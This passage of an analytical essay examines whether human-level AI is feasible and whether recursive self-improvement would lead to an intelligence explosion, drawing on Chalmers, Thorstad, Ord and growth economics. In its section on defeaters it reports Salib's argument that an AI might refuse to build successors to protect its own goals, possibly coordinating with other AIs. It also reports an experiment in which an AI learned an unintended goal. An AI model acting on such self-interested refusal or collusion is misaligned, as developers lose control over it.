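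Those ratios probably overstate the shortfall. Naam estimated the METR side of each ratio from other benchmarks rather than measuring it. Naam's critics also pointed out that some of the tasks staff give an AI may be impossible. If one in five can't be done as stated, even a perfect system succeeds only 80% of the time, and a nearly perfect one has an 80% horizon of zero. But impossible tasks can't explain the whole shortfall. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

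### What has AI proved in mathematics?

In 2026 AI settled several famous questions in mathematics and computer science:

- The unit distance conjecture. Given *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest number grows only very slightly faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.
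- The Jacobian conjecture. This concerns maps built from polynomials. It claimed that if such a map never squashes space flat anywhere, in a precise sense, then another polynomial map undoes it. By July someone had used the model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.
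- The Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm of its October refutation with no human input. After OpenAI released its own refutation, researchers posted simpler proofs within days.
- Matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*, describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that it is exactly 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion steps instead of a trillion. Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and Lean has verified the exponent.
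- The Riemann hypothesis. This claim from 1859, about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out, fell in November to a proof found with AI.

By most standards these results are well above the level of an average adult, and some exceed what any expert had achieved. People often did little more than choose the problem and check or simplify the answer.

But choosing the problem is part of mathematics too. All five questions were more than twenty years old, and mathematicians already agreed that they mattered. Each also has an answer that someone can check with certainty. Developers can train a model on problems like these by having it attempt thousands of proofs and rewarding the ones that work. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this method works best. Ord suspects that performance may plateau in fields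 where answers can't be checked this way.

### What do current systems still do badly?

Language models' most important weakness is probably learning on the job. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, but they can keep notes and reread them, and a long enough prompt can hold a great deal of information. This works well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skill, because a person who has spent six months on a project has usually come to see it differently in ways they couldn't fully write down.

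Models also need far more examples than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), around 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and a trained model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in its prompt. Still, nobody can supply trillions of examples of a skill that is rare in the training data.

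In its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff then decided whether they could use the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, though, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Because there are only a few of these tasks, it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

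Software also lags behind people in physical skill. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies have trained self-driving cars on millions of hours of driving. The teenager, however, already has 17 years of experience of moving objects. Whether this matters for human-level AI depends on whether "cognitive tasks" include driving and plumbing. A paralysed mathematician is no less intelligent for being unable to drive, but a system that couldn't predict what happens when someone tips a glass of water would lack knowledge that every adult has.

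### How wide is the range?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which human abilities correlate in test results. They divide cognition into ten areas worth ten points each and leave out physical skills.

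| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would surely score higher in several areas. The total score more than doubled between the two models, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage because neither could store anything new. Since every area counts equally, a system could score 90 while forgetting each day's work overnight. A person with that condition might be as good as ever at chess or conversation and still be unable to hold most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap with a very long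 prompt or a search tool, which makes a model look more general than it is.

Another approach is to give AI problems it can't have practised. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a list of the abilities it already has can't measure it. Chollet's ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, leading models solved a few per cent of the puzzles. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

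The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched ARC-AGI-3 the following month. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the aim themselves. People could complete all of the games, while leading models scored below 1% at launch. Part of that gap came from wasted moves, because the scoring penalises players who take many more moves than a person would. Models also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2, so launch scores are weak evidence about models released since. A more lasting finding is that models have repeatedly struggled with a new kind of puzzle after doing well on the old kind, whereas people seem to cope with new kinds from the start.

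### Is human-level AI already here?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (2026), argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Their criterion is roughly that a system should have the breadth and depth of competence that we would accept as general intelligence in a person. They do not require perfection or knowledge of every field, since no person has either, and they do not require a machine to think the way people do. Their evidence is the models' conversation, expert-level problem solving and usefulness across many subjects.

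This is a reasonable correction to people who raise the standard every time AI meets it. It's less convincing when it likens a model's gaps to a person's. A physicist who speaks no Chinese could learn some, and that ability to learn is most of what we mean by calling the physicist generally intelligent. A model with fixed weights can pick up a surprising amount within one conversation, but it doesn't keep it afterward. If lasting learning is one of the general range of cognitive tasks, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't be, current systems aren't yet human-level in that respect.

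Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind, both think human-level AI is close, but they set very different standards for it. The Free Press Journal (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported in October that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hardly any human would pass that test. Legg's "minimal AGI" needs only to do the cognitive things that people can typically do. Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reports that Legg calls his 65% estimate provisional. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they know unpublished results but also have reasons to be optimistic.

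LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level generality, partly because their errors compound. If a model has a fixed chance *e* of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With *e* at 1%, it would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. But *e* isn't fixed, because better models make fewer mistakes and detect more of those they make. Time horizons could not have grown otherwise.

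LeCun's argument about data is stronger. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun infers that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that AI needs to learn to predict physical events using what he calls a world model. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems of this kind. But the argument doesn't show how much of that visual data anyone needs for work done at a keyboard, and people who have been blind from birth become excellent programmers.

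Many others have agreed with LeCun. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026. What counts as a current approach has also become less clear, now that companies train models by trial and error and let them use tools and take notes. A respondent could have been right in early 2025 that larger chatbots wouldn't be enough and still be surprised by how much these additions have improved them.

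All of these positions are compatible with the feasibility premise. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think human-level software already exists, and Hassabis and Legg think it soon will. LeCun thinks it will take a different design, which would also run on computers. Someone who rejects the premise has to explain why the remaining weaknesses are permanent when software has already overcome so many others. No one has come close to proving that a program can't have lasting memory, the most persistent zero score in the table.

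## If human-level software is possible, does recursive self-improvement follow?

Suppose someone builds a program that can do whatever an AI researcher does. Since people built it, it can presumably build another program as good as itself, but not necessarily a better one. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that a mind might be able to make its equal, and that equal might make another, without any of them being able to improve indefinitely.

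Chalmers argues from human-level AI to superintelligence with two more premises. His extension premise is that human-level AI will soon be followed by AI more intelligent than any person. His amplification premise is that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. "Soon" means within decades, and both premises hold only absent defeaters.

### Can people improve on the method that worked?

Chalmers argues for the extension premise like this:

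1. If people make human-level AI, they will make it by an extendible method, or by one that soon leads to an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will give AI more intelligent than any person.

An extendible method is a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends mostly on step 1. But a method can meet the definition even if the improved systems are only slightly more intelligent. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers says that a small amount of extendibility is enough. That is true if the software starts out nearly as capable as the best human researchers, but under his definition of AI it might start out only as capable as an average adult.

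Some methods of creating intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but as Chalmers observes, getting better at reproduction wouldn't make the children more intelligent. Whole brain emulation has a similar problem, since a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person.

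Engineers could still do a lot with a working emulation. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestions, which include simplifying the simulated neurons so that the emulation runs faster, and emulating more people. These changes would produce faster minds and more of them, but not cleverer ones, and Bostrom accepts that the improvements may soon run into diminishing returns. Making an emulation cleverer would require changing how the brain works, which probably takes some of the understanding that isn't needed to build an emulation. Chalmers expects that experiments on emulations, or large groups of emulated researchers, would help people find an extendible method.

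A trained network is much easier to extend. Developers can make it larger, give it more data, improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. They have done all of this repeatedly, and the growth in time horizons is good evidence that the method can be extended to roughly human level.

Recursive self-improvement might stop working soon after software reaches human level. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that language models learn mainly from what people have written, which contains few examples of superhuman work. Training by trial and error avoids this limit mainly in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

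Someone could also reject the extension premise by claiming that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. Someone might defend the claim by arguing that even the cleverest people aren't vastly more capable than everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, responds to this argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts, and half the population has each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination much. So Einstein's brain must have worked in nearly the same way as anyone else's, and the best human performance is little evidence of what a different design could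 do.

### The induction

Chalmers argues for amplification by induction, with each generation of AI guaranteeing the next. AI₀ stands for the human designers, and AI₁ for the first AI more intelligent than they are. The ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s is *δ*, so *δ* is 1.1 if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its designers.

1. AI₁ exists.
2. Whenever AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is at least *δ* times as intelligent as itself, absent defeaters.
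3. So AIₙ is at least *δⁿ* times as intelligent as the people who started the process.
4. Superintelligence is some fixed multiple of human intelligence, so some generation will reach it.

If *δ* is 1.1 and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, it takes 49 generations.

This assumes that "100 times human intelligence" means something. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. So the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and computing power doesn't. Thorstad notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

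Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity, an ability whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming might be one. If so, programming ability will explode, and other abilities will rise to the extent they correlate with it. The correlation might be low, since a superb programmer may be a poor diplomat. But that programmer might be able to write a separate program that is good at diplomacy, and Chalmers thinks this weaker connection is more likely to hold.

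### Does a cleverer designer build a proportionately cleverer system?

Step 2 of the induction depends on the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers what happens if the thesis fails and each gain is half the one before. The first generation is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next improves on that by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The total is

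1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The first four generations gain about 20% in total, and all the later ones add only another percentage point or two. If the process started with the best human researchers, it would end with something 21% better than they are. That would be very useful, but nowhere near superintelligence. With a steady 10% gain per generation, ten generations would multiply intelligence by 2.6.

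The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because shrinking gains approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the induction requires every generation to gain at least *δ*, so the gains can't shrink. Chalmers is correct, but requiring this minimum gain makes step 2 harder to believe.

Chalmers's main evidence for step 2 is the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so his success doesn't show that gains will hold up through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that Turing was exceptional specifically at design. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent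 in general, but they didn't design computers.

Chalmers could talk about design ability instead of intelligence, but the example would then have a worse problem, because Turing's machines couldn't design anything and so had no such ability to pass on to a next generation.

Chalmers himself reports an argument that casts doubt on the thesis. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested replacing "machine" with "teacher" in Good's argument. If we could teach someone to be a better teacher than anyone alive, that superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". One reason this hasn't happened is that human brains limit how much any pupil can learn. That limit doesn't apply to AI, because its designers can change the system that learns. Another reason is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who *teach* 10%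 better, and the same could be true of AIs that design AIs.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, which is 49 in the example. Physical limits on computation are therefore an objection only if they take effect before that point.

### Is there a proof that programs can't improve themselves?

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* collects arguments that self-improvement has strict limits, including one meant to show that it is impossible. According to this argument, if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a certain problem, the rewriting is part of solving the problem, so the program could already solve it. But this treats an ability the program could acquire as one it already has, like saying that anyone who could get through medical school can already perform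 surgery.

Yampolskiy takes another argument, based on information theory, from Mahoney. If each program in a series writes the next one without outside input, then anyone can reconstruct the *n*th program by starting with the first and running the process *n* times. The first program and the number *n* therefore fully describe the *n*th program, and *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. So after a million generations, the program contains at most about 20 bits of information that the original didn't.

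The proof is sound, but the amount of information in a program doesn't measure its ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017, began with little more than the rules of Go and a way of learning. After playing against itself for three days, it was far better than any human player. AI researchers also run experiments and collect data, so they do get information from outside.

Yampolskiy's more practical worry is that an AI may not be able to tell whether a change is an improvement. One version might be better at chess and another at poker. Nobody knows how to test intelligence above their own level, and small mistakes that don't affect performance at first could build up over many generations. An AI that can't tell good changes from bad ones will stop improving, however many changes it can think of.

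### Who would do the research?

Software that only matched an average adult might not be able to do AI research at all. Hall suggests there may be an intelligence threshold for self-improvement, so that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. The numbers are guesses, but a threshold is plausible, since chimpanzees would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they had. Running software faster or making more copies of it wouldn't lead to self-improvement if it were below the threshold.

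Human-level software will probably be much better than the average adult at programming and mathematics, which make up a large part of AI research. It is less clear whether it will be good at choosing which experiments to run or at learning from a project over several months.

Even an AI as capable as a top expert might not be enough for recursive self-improvement, because nobody built modern AI alone. François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI's reply quotes at length, argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact never properly learn to speak. An exceptionally clever person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a few thousand words and no writing. Chollet holds that most of our ability to solve problems is in our books, tools and institutions.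 He concludes that civilisation will build superhuman AI, and that one such AI will be no more able to build a better one than any one of us is.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in his 2021 *New Yorker* article *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thinks an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more one examines its hidden assumptions. One of Chiang's central claims is that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. A response called *Until Its Time Comes* mostly accepts this claim. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using technology.

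Chollet and Chiang are right about how people have made progress so far, but they wrongly assume that the AI would be alone. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence by itself rarely gives anyone great influence. But he thinks that simulating a population of even average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. Hall similarly argues that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build a scientific community of them. Those machines could use our libraries and code, so they wouldn't have to start civilisation again.

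MIRI doubts that the AI would need to be a community. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong players. MIRI concludes that people combine their abilities very inefficiently, partly because speech is slow, and that a single mind therefore doesn't need a thousand times the brainpower to beat a thousand people. But Kasparov had studied games by earlier masters, so he was also drawing on a civilisation's knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is a better example for MIRI because it learned without any human games. However, it could simulate a complete game of Go with very little computation, whereas testing an idea about how to train large AI models can take thousands of chips.

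Chollet also claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answers that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has plenty. For example, suppose you predict a coin of unknown bias by using the rule

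P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. It works for any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. People are more general still, since they would also notice if every third toss came up heads. The theorem doesn't rule out software that is as general as people, or more general.

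### What software has that people don't

Training another human expert takes about 25 years, because each person has to learn almost everything from the beginning. Developers can copy a software expert, along with whatever it has learned. They can also edit a copy, test it against the original and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a person. If many copies share one set of weights, developers can train those weights on what all the copies have learned, so that every copy benefits. Current models don't learn this way as they work.

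Software can also run faster on better hardware. Hall calculates that a human-level program running a thousand times as fast as a person could read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

To get an idea of the numbers, take xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips, with its 10^20 operations a second, and assume that human-level software needs Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 to think at human speed. Then:

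- The cluster could run 10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 human-level programs at once.
- Each could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so together they would do the work of about 420,000 people.
- Each would have 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If a program needed more, copies could share one set of weights.

The result depends heavily on how much computation the software is assumed to need. If each copy needed 10^17 operations a second, the cluster could run only 1,000 copies, which would do the work of about 4,200 people.

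*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gets a similar number from the demand for chatbots. It supposes that ChatGPT has 100 million users who each use it for a minute a day, and that a company could devote twice that much computing power to AI research. That would be enough to run about 140,000 programs at once. Because the programs could work longer hours and concentrate better than people, the post estimates that they might do the work of a million people, compared with perhaps 10,000 who contribute to a leading AI system. The number of users is badly out of date, but a human-level program may also need much more computing power than ChatGPT did.

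A hundred times as many automated researchers wouldn't make progress a hundred times faster, because the chips that run them can't run experiments at the same time, and many ideas in AI can't be judged without an experiment. The post suggests that the pace of progress might only double for several years, and MIRI guesses that progress might be 50 times faster with researchers who think a thousand times faster, but neither figure comes from data.

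Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers might almost be enough on their own, even if no one could improve the underlying program. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. However, five years is about 160 million seconds, so by Carlsmith's estimate, running even a hundred geniuses at that speed would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations a second. That is 160,000 times the capacity of the xAI cluster, and no one knows whether so many chips could work together on a single train of thought.

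### What could stop it?

A system that can build its successor might still not do so. Chalmers divides the possible reasons, which he calls defeaters, into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, and motivational ones, where people or AI systems choose not to continue or prevent others from continuing. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

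Governments could ban the research. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. Companies can make the same argument about their competitors. A ban would be easier to enforce if self-improvement needed a cluster of 100,000 chips than if it needed a few computers in an office.

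Developers could also stop voluntarily. *Anthropic suggests slowing AI research until we can align it with human goals* (2026), a news report from June, reports a warning from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI could soon improve itself faster than people can effectively supervise it. But a developer would find it much harder to stop alone than to suggest that everyone slow down.

A less obvious possibility is that the AI itself would refuse. In Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI, which is that the successor's goals might conflict with its own. (He means only that the AI would *act* as if it had goals and fears.)

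Copying the AI's training reward wouldn't solve this problem, because an AI may learn a different goal from the one its trainers reward. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

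Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for producing paper clips but learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster than bending them. The original AI wanted more bending, so the successor is a disaster for its goals. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each AI values only the metal it bends itself.

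Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning a successor, which means giving it the right goals. The AI will wait if it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, but it has no reason to wait if it can align one first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest, so he predicts that progress will stall for a while around human level, at least if the AI gets to decide.

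But an AI might not get to decide whether its successor is built. Developers decide which models to train, and current models already help them build new ones. An AI that mainly wants to do what its developers ask, or that has no long-term goals, wouldn't have Salib's reason to refuse. If 99 AI systems refused and one agreed, that one could build the successor. Salib replies that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating to prevent this, which is possible but hard to rely on. An AI could also gain a great deal by running faster, without training a successor. Salib accepts that this is less risky for the AI, but points out that it might have to build better hardware, which people would probably notice.

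### From "possible" to "will happen"

Human-level software could be possible without anyone ever building it, so its possibility alone doesn't show that recursive self-improvement will happen. That prediction needs up to five further premises, depending on the grade of recursive self-improvement.

| Extra premise | What needs it | How good the case is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the software and can afford to run many copies | Every grade | Strong if current progress continues |
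| The copies can together replace the people who do AI research | A closed loop, and probably an explosion | Good for software at expert level, weak for an average adult |
| The method is extendible | Every grade | Good for trained networks, weak for brain emulation |
| Gains stay roughly proportionate for dozens of generations | An explosion | Weak, since Chalmers's main example is Turing |
| Nobody stops the process, including the AI | Every grade | Depends on politics and on what the AI's goals are |

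Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think an intelligence explosion only about 33% likely. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about which premise is weakest. Chalmers thinks if there is no explosion, the most likely reason is that people or AI systems chose not to have one. Thorstad thinks the gains from self-improvement would shrink even if everyone wanted them to continue.

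## Would the gains compound or fade?

Chalmers's induction requires each generation of AI to improve on the last by at least a fixed percentage, and Thorstad expects that percentage to shrink. Economists have a standard way to study this question for technology in general, and several have applied it to AI. Better AI adds research labour, but discoveries get harder as the easier ones are made. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows down if the second is.

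### The standard model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Ord explains the usual derivation, which starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

1. The speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and on how much researchers have already discovered:

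   d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

2. The number *λ*, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The number *β*, above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth in *A* falls as *A* rises, and a larger *β* makes it fall faster. (*δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.)
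3. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power that runs the AI, *C*, times its efficiency, so *L* = *CA*.
4. Substituting this into the first equation gives

   d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If nobody adds computing power, the outcome depends on the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. When *λ* is greater than *β*, the exponent is above 1, so a 1% rise in *A* speeds up progress by more than 1%, and *A* grows faster than exponentially.

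For example, let *A* start at 1, and let the constants multiply to 1 per year:

- With an exponent of 0.8, *A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5, which is 32 after five years.
- With an exponent of 1, growth is exponential, and *A* is about 148 after five years.
- With an exponent of 1.2, *A* = 1/(1 − 0.2*t*)^5. This is 3,125 after four years and infinite at year five.

After one year, however, the three values are about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, so rough early measurements could hardly tell the cases apart.

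Efficiency grows explosively here, but intelligence does not. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it produces more and more automated researchers that are no more intelligent than the first ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### What if each pass around the loop takes time?

The equation assumes continuous feedback, with each improvement immediately helping with the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build another. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and it greatly affects the result.

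Suppose the generation time is always one year. With an exponent of 1.2, *A* gains *A*^1.2 each year, so it goes from 1 to 2, then to about 4.3, 10, 26 and, after five years, 76. It still grows faster than exponentially, reaching about 300,000 after ten years, but it never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite gains always adds up to a finite total.

For a true singularity, where *A* passes every finite value before some date, Ord proves that two conditions have to hold:

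- The generation time must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many passes fit into a finite time. He names this the Zeno condition.
- *A* must grow without limit over those passes. The gains may get smaller, as long as they don't shrink too fast.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if computer speeds doubled every two years and the researchers responsible were then replaced by programs running on those computers. The first doubling would take two years, the second a year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if successive passes took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity even if each pass multiplied *A* by an enormous number.

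Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but the conditions still show that generation time matters more than the size of each gain. Ord thinks it is very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

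If each pass improves *A* by a roughly constant percentage, which Ord finds plausible, he would expect an explosion to go through these phases:

0. *A* grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
1. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speeds. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Generation times reach their floor, and *A* grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
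3. *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Growth of this kind could still be too fast for people to manage. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The condition *λ* > *β* is equivalent to *λ*/*β* > 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They estimate it from periods of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort.

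Thorstad's main evidence that gains fade comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas have been getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields, including drug development. For every billion dollars of research, companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

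The chip figures support his conclusion less well than they seem to. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so the return to research was about five. If chips had been able to do the research, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the problems got harder, and progress would have sped up. The comparison is rough, because a transistor count doesn't measure research ability and chipmakers also needed more expensive factories. But it does show that gains fade only if ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of research labour grows.

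Estimates for software are closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil, Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson, Anson Ho and their co-authors:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
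| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it.

The answer is uncertain partly because nobody knows how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of about 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold gains a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues got a much lower figure by retraining old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from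 changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. That remaining factor amounts to about 9% a year, which by itself would make the return to research about 0.1 in Tadepalli's formula.

This is a serious problem for any forecast that holds computing power fixed, because better algorithms might then be of little use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train ever larger models. If computing power stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on its growth.

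### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

In the standard model, research needs only labour, but real AI research also needs chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power.

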